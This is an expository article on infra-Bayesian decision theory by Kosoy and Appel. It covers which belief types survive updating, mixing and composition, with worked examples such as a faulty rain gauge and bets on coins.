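An agent with a crisp belief would have no reason to stake only a quarter dollar. Let g be the payoff of a one-dollar bet, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a stake of x dollars, the equation for crisp beliefs gives h(½ + xg) = ½ + x·h(g). This is a straight line in x, so staking everything or staking nothing is always optimal.

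The degrees of membership explain the choice of stake. Certainty of outcome 1 has degree 1, a fair coin has degree 2/3 and certainty of outcome 0 has degree 1/3. Maximising h means finding the largest v such that the agent ends up with at least v on outcome 1 and at least v/3 on outcome 0. The largest such v is ¾, and the agent holds back a quarter dollar for outcome 0.

### Does such a belief describe facts?

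Kosoy offered this example to a commenter who was summarising the sequence for the Alignment Newsletter and doubted that a belief could both reflect reality and express risk aversion. The commenter imagined a string of bits in which the even-numbered ones come from a fair coin and the odd-numbered ones from another agent, who seems slightly more likely to choose 1. A risk-averse person might make a small bet that an odd bit will be 1, but someone who treats the agent's choices as Knightian uncertainty would never bet on the odd bits. The commenter wondered whether a set of a-measures constructed to produce the small bet would mean anything.

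The 3δ₀ example didn't satisfy him. He thought some aspect of reality should determine which a-measures are in the set, but here the set seemed to rationalise behaviour that someone had already chosen. Kosoy replied with the membership reading. Appel replied that an agent can hold several hypotheses, and that betting on the odd bits can be optimal under one that is more informative about them. The agent would then bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

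Kosoy's reply gives non-crisp beliefs of the three types a definite content, because the membership function determines what the agent can count on under each possible true distribution. It doesn't explain where the degrees of membership come from. Under the 3δ₀ belief, every distribution has a degree of at least 1/3, so learning the true distribution could never show the belief to be false. If the generating a-measure were 2δ₀, the best stake would be a sixth of a dollar, and no fact about the two outcomes is a reason to choose 3 over 2. The choice depends on how much the agent wants to keep if outcome 0 occurs, which looks like a preference.

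The agent's choice also depends on the zero point of utility. If f is the agent's total wealth, the agent bets a quarter dollar. If f is only its gain or loss from the bet, a stake of x on outcome 1 has value min(−3x, x) = −3x, and the agent refuses to bet. A purely factual claim about the outcomes should not depend on where zero is set.

Kosoy might accept much of this, since in her reply she describes beliefs in terms of desiderata, the guarantees one wants an agent to meet. Earlier in the thread she mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under some mild assumptions, any series of ever stronger requirements on a policy has an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which optimising amounts to meeting the strongest achievable requirement. The bet is a small example, with one requirement for each v. If the theorem holds, a non-crisp belief can encode the designer's goals in its a-measures as well as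 facts about the environment, and the commenter was right that facts alone need not determine the a-measures.

λ and b depend more on facts when they come from updating a credal set on an observation, though b still depends on the agent's utility function.

### Entropy

Kosoy and Appel define a Shannon entropy for infradistributions over finitely many outcomes, and it captures some types better than others. For a probability distribution μ, the entropy S(μ) = −Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ measures the expected length of a message reporting the outcome, in the best code for μ. For an infradistribution, they show that

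S(h) = the highest λ·S(μ) over minimal points (λμ, b) with λ + b = 1.

The entropy of a crisp belief is the highest entropy of any distribution in its credal set. In coding terms, a sender chooses a code while Murphy chooses the distribution that makes the messages longest. In the urn example, Murphy makes all three colours equally likely, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The entropy depends on how h changes near the constant payoff 1, so only the minimal points that give that payoff its value of 1 count. These are the points with λ + b = 1. All the minimal points of a cohomogeneous belief, including any crisp one, meet this condition. For the belief generated by 3δ₀ and δ₁, only δ₁ meets it, so the entropy is 0, the same as for certainty of outcome 1, even though the agent holds back a quarter dollar in case outcome 0 occurs. Appel suspects that entropy will be relevant only for cohomogeneous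 beliefs.

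## Which types survive updating on evidence?

Updating on evidence preserves only two of the named types, and each only under a particular assumption about the payoff the agent would have received without the observation. Kosoy and Appel proved that a homogeneous belief stays homogeneous if that payoff is 0, and a cohomogeneous belief stays cohomogeneous if it is 1. A crisp belief can end up outside all the named types.

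### The update rule

An update needs two functions besides the belief h. The likelihood function L gives each outcome's probability of producing the observation. If the observation is that some event occurred, L is 1 for outcomes in the event and 0 for the rest. The off-event utility g is the payoff the agent assumes for outcomes that the observation rules out.

Suppose f is a payoff function on the outcomes that remain possible. The old belief can only value payoff functions on all the outcomes, so the rule first extends f to

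Lf + (1 − L)g,

which equals f where L = 1, equals g where L = 0 and blends the two in between. The updated belief is

(h|g,L)(f) = [h(Lf + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g)] / [h(L + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g)].

The numerator is the value of receiving f on the event minus the value of receiving 0 there, with g fixed elsewhere. The denominator is the same difference with 1 in place of f. The updated belief therefore gives 0 the value 0 and 1 the value 1, as normalisation requires.

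In terms of sets, the update changes each a-measure (λμ, b) in three steps:

1. Multiply the measure of each outcome by L, which reduces the mass from λ to λμ(L).
2. Add λμ((1−L)g), the expected payoff in the discarded part, to b.
3. Subtract h((1−L)g) from b, then divide both the measure and b by the denominator.

If the belief is a single probability distribution μ, then g cancels and the rule reduces to μ(Lf)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule. If it contains several distributions, they can give different expected payoffs in the discarded part, so g can affect which of them Murphy picks.

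Kosoy and Appel use a likelihood function instead of a plain event partly because evidence can be noisy. Another reason is that, on a continuous space such as the real line, h is defined only for continuous payoffs, and switching from f to g at the edge of an event would usually make the payoff discontinuous. They derive the general rule from the rule for events by adding to each outcome a record of whether the observation occurred, then updating on the event that it did.

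If g stays the same, updating on L and then on L′ gives the same belief as a single update on the product LL′, so the order of the evidence doesn't matter.

### A faulty rain gauge

An automatic gauge records whether it rained overnight, but on some nights it fails. The outcomes are rain, dry and unobserved. The agent's belief is crisp and consists of all mixtures of two distributions:

| Distribution | Rain | Dry | Unobserved |
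|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| μ₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the morning, a light shows that the gauge took a reading, but the agent hasn't yet seen which one. The event "rain or dry" has probability 0.8 under μ₁ and 0.4 under μ₂. Conditional on this event, the probability of rain is ½ under μ₁ and ¼ under μ₂.

Suppose the agent would have received 1 if the gauge had failed, so g = 1. The lowest probability of a failure is 0.2, so h((1−L)g) = 0.2 and the denominator is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Trimming μ₁ leaves a mass of 0.8 and adds 0.2 to b. After the shift and the rescaling, it has λ = 1 and b = 0. Trimming μ₂ leaves a mass of 0.4 and adds 0.6 to b, which become λ = ½ and b = (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = ½. Other values of g give different beliefs from the same evidence:

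| g | Denominator | (λ, b) from μ₁ | (λ, b) from μ₂ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | homogeneous |
| ½ | 0.6 | (4/3, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | none of the named types |
| 1 | 0.8 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | cohomogeneous |

Before the update, both distributions were at (1, 0) in the λ–b plane. After an update with a constant g, the minimal points lie on a line with slope −g. For g = 0, the line is horizontal and follows the homogeneous ray. For g = 1, it follows the cohomogeneous segment. For g = ½, it passes above (1, 0), so the updated belief contains no ordinary probability distribution, and a sure payoff of 0.4 is worth about 0.53. For g = 2, the minimal points include (1, 0) and (½, 1), and the belief is only 1-Lipschitz.

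The denominators in the table follow a simple formula. For a crisp belief and a constant g between 0 and 1, the denominator is

(1 − g) × (lowest probability of the event) + g × (highest probability of the event).

With g = 0, a single distribution that rules out the observation therefore makes the denominator zero. Suppose we add to the agent's belief a third distribution under which the gauge always fails. If g = 0, Murphy can pick this distribution and leave the agent with 0, whatever it would win on rain or dry. If g = 1, the denominator is still 0.8, and the third distribution becomes the a-measure with λ = 0 and b = 1. For any constant g above 0, the update of a crisp belief fails only if every distribution rules out the observation.

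In general, a zero denominator means receiving 1 instead of 0 on the event would not raise the worst-case value. Kosoy and Appel interpret the denominator as a probability when g = 0, and otherwise as a measure of how much the agent has at stake in the event. If the agent mixes several hypotheses, updating removes any hypothesis under which it has nothing at stake in the event.

### Dynamic consistency

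Dynamic consistency means that an agent which has planned how to respond to an observation still wants to follow the plan after making the observation. The update rule guarantees this when g is the payoff that the plan gives off the event. To compare two payoff functions f and f′, the rule subtracts the same number from both values and divides both by the same positive number, neither of which affects the order. Therefore

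(h|g,L)(f) ≥ (h|g,L)(f′) exactly when h(Lf + (1−L)g) ≥ h(Lf′ + (1−L)g).

The updated ranking on the left is the same as the agent's earlier ranking of the two complete plans on the right.

Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if it rains and a fixed payoff of 0.4, and either choice takes effect only if the gauge works.

| g | Bet, before update | Sure 0.4, before update | Bet, after update | Sure 0.4, after update |
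|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| ½ | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The agent's preference changes at g = 0.55. If a gauge failure is worth a lot to the agent, μ₂ is good for the agent because it makes failure likely, so Murphy picks μ₁, which also makes rain more likely. If a failure is worth little, Murphy picks μ₂, under which the bet on rain is poor.

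An agent that uses the wrong g loses this guarantee. Suppose it would receive ½ after a failure but updates with g = 1. It then takes the bet, although it had earlier valued that plan at 0.40 and the alternative at 0.42. The agent also cannot always choose its actions in each branch of a plan separately, because the g for one branch depends on its choices in the others. Two agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs if their plans or utility functions differ.

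A reader of Kosoy and Appel's posts asked why the earlier self's ranking should count as correct rather than the later self's. Kosoy replied that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective. Both update rules describe what happens if the earlier self can make later selves act on its preferences. She added that dynamic consistency is especially useful for learning algorithms, because their regret bounds are defined from the prior's point of view. She accepted that the earlier self sometimes has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for example if the agent learns from running computations.

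Another reader thought the requirement might be too strong for modelling people, who aren't dynamically consistent, and proposed a weaker one that only limits how much an agent loses through inconsistency. Kosoy saw no need to weaken a requirement the theory already meets, although she expected some practical algorithms to use simplified updates. The same reader suggested that consistency takes extra computation, which may not be worthwhile if nothing in the environment exploits inconsistent agents. It does take extra computation, because the update requires the agent to know what its plan would earn on outcomes it has already ruled out.

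### Conditioning each distribution separately

A simpler method applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the credal set and keeps all the results. This method, known as full Bayesian updating, needs no off-event utility and keeps the belief crisp. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* provides axioms for it and lists Fagin and Halpern, Wasserman and Kadane, and Jaffray among those who proposed it.

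In the rain example, it leaves every probability of rain from ¼ to ½. The bet on rain is then worth 0.25, so the agent prefers the sure 0.4. But if a failure of the gauge would have paid 1, the agent preferred the bet before updating, by 0.60 to 0.52. An agent that updates this way would plan to bet on rain, then switch to the sure 0.4 when the light came on.

Conditioning each distribution separately is a problem partly because it discards relative likelihoods. The observation was twice as probable under μ₁ as under μ₂, but Murphy can choose either conditional distribution as freely as before.

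One can also see the inconsistency in terms of g. Write μ(f|L) for the expected value of f conditional on the observation. For a crisp belief and a constant c, the equation for crisp beliefs gives

h(Lf + (1−L)c) = c + h(L(f − c)).

The last term is the lowest value of μ(L)·(μ(f|L) − c) over the credal set. If every distribution in the set gives the observation positive probability, this is 0 exactly when c is the lowest conditional expectation of f. Separate conditioning therefore gives each bet the value c for which the complete plan, with g = c, is also worth c. For the bet on rain, g = 0.25, and for the sure payoff, g = 0.4. The agent is in effect comparing plans that pay different amounts after a failure, so its ranking need not match any ranking that uses the same g for both.

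### Proofs for the two types that survive

The proof for homogeneous beliefs is short. If g = 0, then h((1−L)g) = h(0) = 0, and the update rule becomes

(h|0,L)(f) = h(Lf)/h(L).

If h is homogeneous, multiplying f by a ≥ 0 multiplies h(Lf) by a and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the updated belief is also homogeneous. In the set representation, every minimal point starts with b = 0, and the update adds nothing to b because the discarded outcomes have value 0.

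For cohomogeneous beliefs it helps to work with losses, measured from a payoff of 1. Let

k(u) = 1 − h(1 − u)

be the worst-case loss when the payoff falls short of 1 by u. Cohomogeneity says that k(au) = a·k(u) for a ≥ 0. If g = 1, the extended payoff Lf + (1−L) equals 1 − L(1−f), so its shortfall is L(1−f). Substituting this into the update rule gives

(h|1,L)(f) = 1 − k(L(1−f))/k(L).

The updated worst-case loss is therefore k(Lu)/k(L), which has the same form as the g = 0 rule for values. Multiplying u by a constant a multiplies this loss by a, so the updated belief is cohomogeneous.

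The same result follows from the sets. A minimal point of a cohomogeneous belief has the form (λμ, 1 − λ). Trimming removes λμ(1−L) from its mass, and with g = 1 the update adds the same amount to b, so the mass and b still sum to 1. The update then subtracts h(1−L) from b and divides both by 1 − h(1−L), which brings the sum back to 1.

A crisp belief is both homogeneous and cohomogeneous, so it stays homogeneous when updated with g = 0 and cohomogeneous when updated with g = 1, as in the rain example. The same example shows that neither result holds for the other value of g. With g = 0, a cohomogeneous belief gets a mass of 2, and with g = 1, a homogeneous belief gets a positive b. The updated belief is not C-additive in either case.

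A 1-Lipschitz belief can stop being 1-Lipschitz when updated with g = 1, as it can with g = 0. One example is the C-additive belief generated by two a-measures: certainty that the gauge fails, with b = 0, and certainty of rain, with b = ½. With g = 1, the value h(1−L) is min(1, ½) = ½, so the denominator is also ½. The update then turns certainty of rain into an a-measure with λ = 2 and b = 0, so the updated belief isn't 1-Lipschitz and therefore isn't C-additive.

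The general type survives every update with a nonzero denominator. Appel verified that the technical conditions still hold, including compact almost-support. The masses stay bounded because trimming can't increase them and rescaling divides them all by the same number. However, this division can raise λ above 1. Without the division, the two masses in the rain example would be 0.8 and 0.4 for every g, and a 1-Lipschitz belief would always remain 1-Lipschitz.

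### Ignoring what happens off the event

The update rule requires a g even when the agent doesn't care what would have happened without the observation. Kosoy and Appel at first associated this indifference with g = 0, which gives the closest parallel to ordinary conditioning. Appel later argued that g = 1 represents the indifference better.

Assuming g = 0 means assuming that things go as badly as possible if the observation doesn't occur. The distributions that made the observation least likely then tend to be the worst case and determine the agent's values, even though the evidence counts against them. With g = 1, things go well without the observation, so the distributions that made it most likely tend to determine the values. Appel prefers g = 1 because he considers this clearly more sensible.

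The rain example shows the difference in an extreme form if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With g = 0, the a-measure from μ₁ assigns 1 to rain and 1 to dry, while the one from μ₂ assigns them ¼ and ¾. Both of μ₂'s measures are smaller, so μ₂ always gives the lowest value. The agent therefore acts as if the probability of rain were ¼, its conditional probability under μ₂, which predicted the observation worse than μ₁ did.

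With g = 1, the a-measures can be compared by expected loss. The a-measure from μ₁ gives weight ½ to a loss on rain and ½ to a loss on dry, while the one from μ₂ gives them weights 1/8 and 3/8. Murphy chooses the larger expected loss, so μ₁ always determines the value, and the agent acts as if the probability of rain were ½.

This result resembles maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions them on it. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) defined rules of this kind for sets of distributions, along with Bayesian update rules for non-additive probabilities. They found that the two approaches agree for decision makers who can be described both ways.

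The g = 1 update is less drastic than maximum likelihood in general. For a crisp belief, it gives f the value

1 − (highest value of μ(L)·μ(1−f|L)) / (highest value of μ(L)).

A distribution under which the observation was less likely can still set the value if it makes the conditional loss large enough. For example, suppose μ₂ is (0, 0.6, 0.4) instead. It gives the event a probability of 0.6, less than the 0.8 under μ₁, but it rules out rain. The three methods then value the bet on rain differently:

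| Method | Value of the bet on rain |
|---|---|
| condition each distribution separately | 0 |
| update with g = 1 | 0.25 |
| maximum likelihood | 0.5 |

The updated belief in this variant is not crisp, even if payoffs stay between 0 and 1. Halving the prize leaves the value of the bet at 0.25, whereas under a crisp belief, the value would halve too.

For bets on events, the g = 1 update has an older counterpart. If A is part of the observed event E, a bet that pays 1 on A has the updated value

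[h(A or not E) − h(not E)] / [1 − h(not E)],

where h of an event means its lowest probability. This is the formula of the Dempster–Shafer rule, which *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* describes as one of the two most widely supported ways to update ambiguous beliefs. According to the same paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler provided the axioms for it.

Appel's argument for choosing 1 over 0 is convincing when the agent has no stake in the discarded outcomes and 1 is the best possible payoff. If payoffs can be much larger than 1, an off-event utility of 1 may be a bad result, which again gives Murphy a reason to favour the distributions that made the observation unlikely. An agent with a stake in the discarded outcomes should use its actual payoff there, since no fixed constant makes it dynamically consistent.

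### Evidence with the same probability under every distribution

A crisp belief remains crisp if all its distributions give the observation the same probability p and g is constant. The denominator and the mass of every trimmed distribution are then both p, so dividing gives λ = 1. The expected payoff in the discarded part is g·(1 − p) for every distribution, so the shift removes it completely and leaves b = 0. The result is the same as conditioning each distribution separately.

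If g varies between outcomes, λ is still 1, but the distributions can give different expected payoffs in the discarded part. The shift then removes only the lowest of these payoffs, and the updated belief is C-additive. Equal probabilities are also necessary for C-additivity. Each trimmed distribution has mass μ(L) divided by a shared constant, so the masses can all be 1 only if μ(L) is the same for every distribution.

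Suppose someone flips a fair coin and a second coin whose probability of heads, q, is completely unknown, and an assistant reports only whether the two match. The probability of a match is ½ whatever q is. If the assistant reports a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is q, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

With a constant g, the agent is now completely ignorant about a coin that it knows to be fair. A bet on heads was worth ½ before the report and is worth 0 after it. It would also be worth 0 if the assistant had reported that the coins didn't match. This widening of a belief after an observation is called dilation, and it seems to give the agent a reason to avoid the report.

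The constant g is wrong, however, if the agent holds the bet on heads whatever the assistant reports. In that case g is 1 if the coins don't match and the fair coin lands heads, and 0 if they don't match and it lands tails. The expected payoff in the discarded part is (1 − q)/2, which becomes b = 1 − q after the update. The bet on heads pays 1 with probability q, so its value is

q + (1 − q) = 1

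for every q. A sure payoff of c is worth only c, because Murphy can choose q = 1 and make b zero. The agent therefore keeps its bet unless someone offers it at least 1.

This agrees with the ranking before the report. Holding the bet in both cases guarantees an expected payoff of ½. Exchanging it for c after a match guarantees only c/2, since Murphy can choose a second coin that always lands heads. The guaranteed utility in the C-additive belief reflects how the two branches of the plan offset each other. Separate conditioning loses this information, even though the evidence doesn't favour any distribution over another.

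### Sharp beliefs

Suppose a sharp belief allows the outcomes in a compact set C, and the agent observes an event E that contains some but not all of them. With g = 1, Murphy can choose an outcome in both C and E, where the agent receives f, or an outcome in C but outside E, where it receives 1. The update needs no shift or rescaling, because h((1−L)g) = 0 and the denominator is 1. The updated value of f is therefore the smaller of 1 and the lowest value of f on the intersection of C and E.

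If payoffs never exceed 1, the first of these numbers has no effect. The updated belief is then sharp, and its possible outcomes are those in the intersection. This is the natural way to update the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0". If the first bit turns out to be 1, the agent keeps the sequences that fit both the hypothesis and the observation, and remains ignorant of the other odd-numbered bits.

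If payoffs can exceed 1, updating is no longer the same as taking the intersection. A payoff of 2 on every remaining sequence is worth only 1, because Murphy can choose a sequence that starts with 0 and leave the agent with g. The updated set contains the a-measure with λ = 0 and b = 1, so the belief is cohomogeneous but not crisp.

With g = 0, the same observation makes the denominator zero because Murphy can always choose a sequence that starts with 0. With g = ½, the update is possible but distorts the agent's preferences. Any payoff of ½ or more on the remaining sequences has value 1, so the agent is indifferent between a sure 0.6 and a sure 0.9.

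An agent that starts out completely ignorant may not learn from evidence if it updates by intersection. For example, if it knows nothing about a sequence of bits and observes a thousand 1s in a row, then with g = 1 and payoffs up to 1 it is still completely ignorant about the next bit. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same result, as does separately conditioning each distribution that allows the observation. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) notes that both of these methods have problems with complete ignorance and proposes a more general rule that avoids them. Under this rule, the agent keeps the conditional beliefs in which it has more confidence and gives up those in which it has less. Infra-Bayesian agents instead learn such patterns by mixing complete ignorance with more specific hypotheses.

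## Which types survive mixing and composition?

Mixing hypotheses under a prior preserves every named type except sharp. Unions, intersections and chains of beliefs about successive events preserve all of them, as long as every input belief has the type. Updating preserves types less reliably than these operations do. Even when a type is preserved, the combined belief can behave unexpectedly. For example, adding a later event to a model can change the value of a bet on an earlier one.

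### Mixing hypotheses under a prior

Suppose an agent has hypotheses h₁, h₂, … and gives them prior probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂, …. The mixture values each payoff function at its average value under the hypotheses:

h(f) = ζ₁h₁(f) + ζ₂h₂(f) + …

We can think of a mixture as drawing a hypothesis at random and then letting Murphy pick the worst a-measure in it. As with crisp beliefs, the mixture's set consists of all the weighted averages that take one element from each hypothesis.

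Each point of the mixture is a weighted average of points from the component hypotheses, so its mass λ and guaranteed utility b are the weighted averages of theirs. It can be minimal only if every component point with positive weight is minimal, because otherwise we could lower the b of a component point, which would lower the average b too. So if all the minimal points of every hypothesis have b = 0, all the minimal points of the mixture do too. The same reasoning works for the conditions λ + b = 1, λ = 1 and λ ≤ 1, and therefore for crisp beliefs.

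Sharp beliefs are different because their definition also restricts μ. Certainty of heads and certainty of tails are both sharp, but an equal mixture of them gives heads probability ½, so it is not sharp. A mixture of different sharp beliefs is never sharp, because sharp beliefs are extreme points of the space of crisp beliefs, but it is still crisp.

Mixing beliefs of different types can produce a belief of neither type. A mixture of a cohomogeneous belief and a C-additive one is still 1-Lipschitz, because both components are. But an equal mixture of the homogeneous belief min(3f(0), f(1)) and the cohomogeneous belief min(f(1), ½f(0) + ½) belongs to none of the named types, because it has a minimal point with λ = 1.75 and b = 0.25.

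With infinitely many hypotheses, the average may not exist. Kosoy and Appel require the Lipschitz constants of the hypotheses to have a finite average under the prior. The Lipschitz constant is the largest mass λ among the minimal points (or the least upper bound, if there is no largest). Suppose the n-th hypothesis is the homogeneous belief

hₙ(f) = min(2ⁿf(0), f(1)),

with prior probability 1/2ⁿ. Each hypothesis adds 2ⁿ/2ⁿ = 1 to the average Lipschitz constant, so the average is infinite. A constant payoff of −1 is worth −2ⁿ under the n-th hypothesis, and its value under the mixture is −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which is not a number the agent can use.

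Restricting payoffs to the range from 0 to 1 makes every value finite, but the mixture still isn't an infradistribution. A ticket that pays 1 on outcome 1 and 0 on outcome 0 is worth 0. Raising its payoff on outcome 0 to 1/2ᵏ raises its value to (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is k + 1 times the change in payoff. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no Lipschitz constant is big enough.

If λ ≤ 1 throughout, the average can't exceed 1. An agent can therefore mix any number of cohomogeneous, C-additive or crisp hypotheses without checking the average, but it has to check it for homogeneous ones.

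### The infra-Bayes posterior

When the agent makes an observation, it can update each hypothesis separately and then mix the results with new weights. Let Pᵢ be the denominator in the update of hᵢ, which measures what the agent has at stake in the observation under that hypothesis. The numerator of the same update is Pᵢ·(hᵢ|g,L)(f). The mixture's numerator and denominator are the averages of those of the hypotheses, so

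(h|g,L)(f) = Σ ζᵢPᵢ·(hᵢ|g,L)(f) / Σ ζᵢPᵢ.

The agent multiplies each prior probability by Pᵢ and rescales the products to add up to 1. If each hypothesis is a single probability distribution, Pᵢ is the probability of the observation and the formula is Bayes' theorem.

Suppose an agent considers three hypotheses about a sequence of bits: all the bits are 1, all the bits are 0, and complete ignorance. Each has prior probability 1/3. A bet that pays 1 if the second bit is 1 is worth 1/3, because it is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the others.

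When the first bit turns out to be 1, the agent drops "all 0s" because it has P = 0 for any g. "All 1s" has P = 1. Under complete ignorance, Murphy can choose a first bit of 0 and leave the agent with g, so P is only g when g is a constant between 0 and 1.

| g | Weight of "all 1s" | Weight of ignorance | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

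The agent has learned something by ruling out "all 0s", as shown by the bet now being worth more for every g in the table. Another thousand 1s would not change the weights, because they are consistent with both remaining hypotheses and leave the stakes at 1 and g.

A hypothesis can have a high Pᵢ without having predicted the data well. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips. If g = 1, the coin hypothesis has P = 1/2ⁿ after n bits, whereas complete ignorance still has P = 1, even if the coin hypothesis is true. This is because under complete ignorance Murphy could have chosen the observed bits, which leaves the agent's whole payoff at stake. An agent that updates with a constant g of 1 would therefore put more and more weight on complete ignorance as it watches a fair coin. It is still dynamically consistent if every other sequence of bits would in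 fact have given a payoff of 1.

### When the prior is a credal set

The agent may also be uncertain about the prior, with no probabilities for the candidates. Its prior is then a credal set over the hypotheses, and Murphy chooses the weights as well. Let E stand for the worst-case average over this set, and let Bᵢ = hᵢ((1−L)g) be the value that hᵢ gives to the discarded part alone. Kosoy and Appel show that the posterior value of f is

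[E(Pᵢ·(hᵢ|g,L)(f) + Bᵢ) − E(Bᵢ)] / [E(Pᵢ + Bᵢ) − E(Bᵢ)].

With a single prior, E is linear, so the Bᵢ cancel and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With a credal set, different priors can be the worst case for different terms, so the Bᵢ don't cancel and the posterior is no longer a fixed reweighting of the hypotheses.

Suppose "all 1s" has prior probability q, where q is between ¼ and ¾, and otherwise the bits are fair coin flips. Suppose also that the first bit is 1 and g = 1. A bet that the next bit is 0 is then worth 1/14, with Murphy choosing q = ¾. A bet that it is 1 is worth 11/14, or about 0.79, with Murphy choosing q = ¼.

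An agent with q = ¼ as its only prior would value the second bet at 0.7. The value is higher here because a low q makes the observation less likely, so the a-measure for q = ¼ has λ = 5/7 and guaranteed utility b = 2/7.

### Union and intersection

If the agent has two beliefs h₁ and h₂ and Murphy chooses between them, the value of a payoff f is min(h₁(f), h₂(f)). The corresponding set of a-measures is the union of the two beliefs' sets, plus the mixtures, limits and redundant points that the definition of an infradistribution requires.

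Every minimal point of the combined set is a minimal point of one of the two sets or a mixture of such points, so the conditions on λ and b still hold. Sharp beliefs also stay sharp, because if Murphy can choose any outcome in C₁ or C₂, he can choose any outcome in their union.

A union of infinitely many beliefs needs a shared bound on their Lipschitz constants, and the same compact sets must work as almost-supports for all of them. For example, certainty of n is an infradistribution for every natural number n, but the union of these beliefs is complete ignorance about the natural numbers, which lacks compact almost-support.

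Intersection combines information instead. If two credal sets are both correct, the true distribution lies in both, as when the player with the urn learns that at least 15 balls are black. For infradistributions in general, the combined belief is the set H₁ ∩ H₂, and its functional is

h(f) = the highest value of p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂),

over all p between 0 and 1 and all payoffs with pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ ≤ f. The agent may split a bet into parts and use the better-informed belief for each part.

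For example, suppose one belief gives red a probability of at least 1/3 and leaves everything else open, while another does the same for black. A bet that pays 1 on red or black is worth 1/3 under each belief alone. The same bet is an even mixture of a bet that pays 2 on red and a bet that pays 2 on black. The red bet is worth 2/3 under the first belief and the black bet is worth 2/3 under the second, so the combined value is 2/3.

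Intersection preserves the types. Suppose (λμ, b) is a minimal point of the intersection, and let b₁ and b₂ be the lowest constants that the two sets pair with the measure λμ. Then b is the larger of b₁ and b₂. If b₁ and b₂ are both 0, so is b. If λ + b₁ and λ + b₂ are both 1, then b₁ = b₂ and λ + b = 1. All three a-measures have the same mass λ, so the C-additive and 1-Lipschitz types are also preserved. The intersection of two sharp beliefs allows exactly the outcomes that both allow.

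The intersection of two infradistributions may not be an infradistribution. Certainty of heads and certainty of tails, for example, have no a-measure in common. Two sets can also have an intersection that is not empty but is not normalised. Consider two C-additive beliefs about a coin, one generated by (heads, 0) and (tails, ½), the other by (heads, ½) and (tails, 0), where each pair lists an outcome held with certainty and its b. In the intersection, a distribution that gives tails probability q has b equal to the larger of q/2 and (1 − q)/2. This is never below ¼, so h(0) is ¼ instead of the required 0. The two beliefs don't contradict each other, and subtracting ¼ from every b normalises their intersection.

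Kosoy and Appel show that the intersection of a family of beliefs is an infradistribution as long as it is normalised, which means that it contains an a-measure with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1. For an infinite family, it is enough that every finite subfamily has an intersection that is an infradistribution.

### Pushforward and pullback

Suppose t is a continuous function from X to Y, such as the function that adds up two dice. The pushforward turns a belief h about x into a belief about t(x). It values a payoff f on Y at h(f∘t), which is the value h gives to receiving f(t(x)). The pullback turns a belief about t(x) into the least informative belief about x that agrees with it. For example, if the agent is certain that two dice add up to 7, the pullback is complete ignorance about which of the six possible pairs came up.

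Pushforwards and pullbacks don't change the λ or b of any a-measure, so the types defined by λ and b survive both. Sharp beliefs also survive, because a pushforward replaces the set C of possible outcomes with its image under t, and a pullback replaces it with its preimage. A pullback requires that the belief not depend on payoffs at values that t never takes. It also requires the preimage of every compact set to be compact, since the pullback might otherwise contain too much uncertainty to be an infradistribution.

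Pulling a belief back and then pushing it forward returns the original belief, but pushing it forward first and then pulling it back can lose information. For example, an agent that knows two dice are fair and independent, but keeps only its belief about their sum, can't recover what it knew about each die.

### Beliefs about successive events

An infrakernel K from X to Y gives each x in X an infradistribution K(x) over Y. It describes what the agent would believe about y if it knew x. Kosoy and Appel impose three conditions:

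- The Lipschitz constants of all the K(x) have a common upper bound.
- The value K(x)(f) varies continuously with x, for every payoff f.
- When x ranges over a compact set, the same compact subsets of Y serve as almost-supports for all the K(x).

If X is finite, any assignment of infradistributions meets these conditions.

The semidirect product h ⋉ K combines a belief h about x and an infrakernel K into a belief about the pair (x, y). To find the value of a payoff f(x, y), let v(x) be the value that K(x) gives to f with x held fixed, for each x. Then (h ⋉ K)(f) = h(v).

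Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is between ¼ and ½. The probability that a train is late is between ½ and ¾ if it rains, and between 0 and ¼ if it stays dry. A winning bet pays 1.

| Bet | v(rain) | v(dry) | Murphy's chance of rain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the train is late | ½ | 0 | ¼ | 1/8 |
| the train is on time | ¼ | ¾ | ½ | ½ |
| rain and late, or dry and on time | ½ | ¾ | ½ | 5/8 |

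For the third bet, Murphy makes the train as punctual as he can in the rain and as late as he can in dry weather. The joint belief allows this because his choice in the second stage can depend on x.

In terms of sets, Murphy picks an a-measure (λμ, b) for the first stage and an a-measure (λₓμₓ, bₓ) from K(x) for each x. Let M and B be the averages of λₓ and bₓ when x is drawn from μ. The joint a-measure then has mass λM and guaranteed utility b + λB. The second term has a factor of λ because the agent only collects bₓ by way of the first stage. These two expressions show that each type survives if h and every K(x) have it:

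- If b and every bₓ are 0, then b + λB = 0, so the joint belief is homogeneous.
- If every λₓ + bₓ is 1, then M + B = 1. The mass and guaranteed utility add up to λ(M + B) + b = λ + b = 1, so the joint belief is cohomogeneous.
- If λ and every λₓ are 1, so is λM, and if none of them exceeds 1, neither does λM. This covers the C-additive and 1-Lipschitz types, and with the homogeneous case it covers crisp beliefs.

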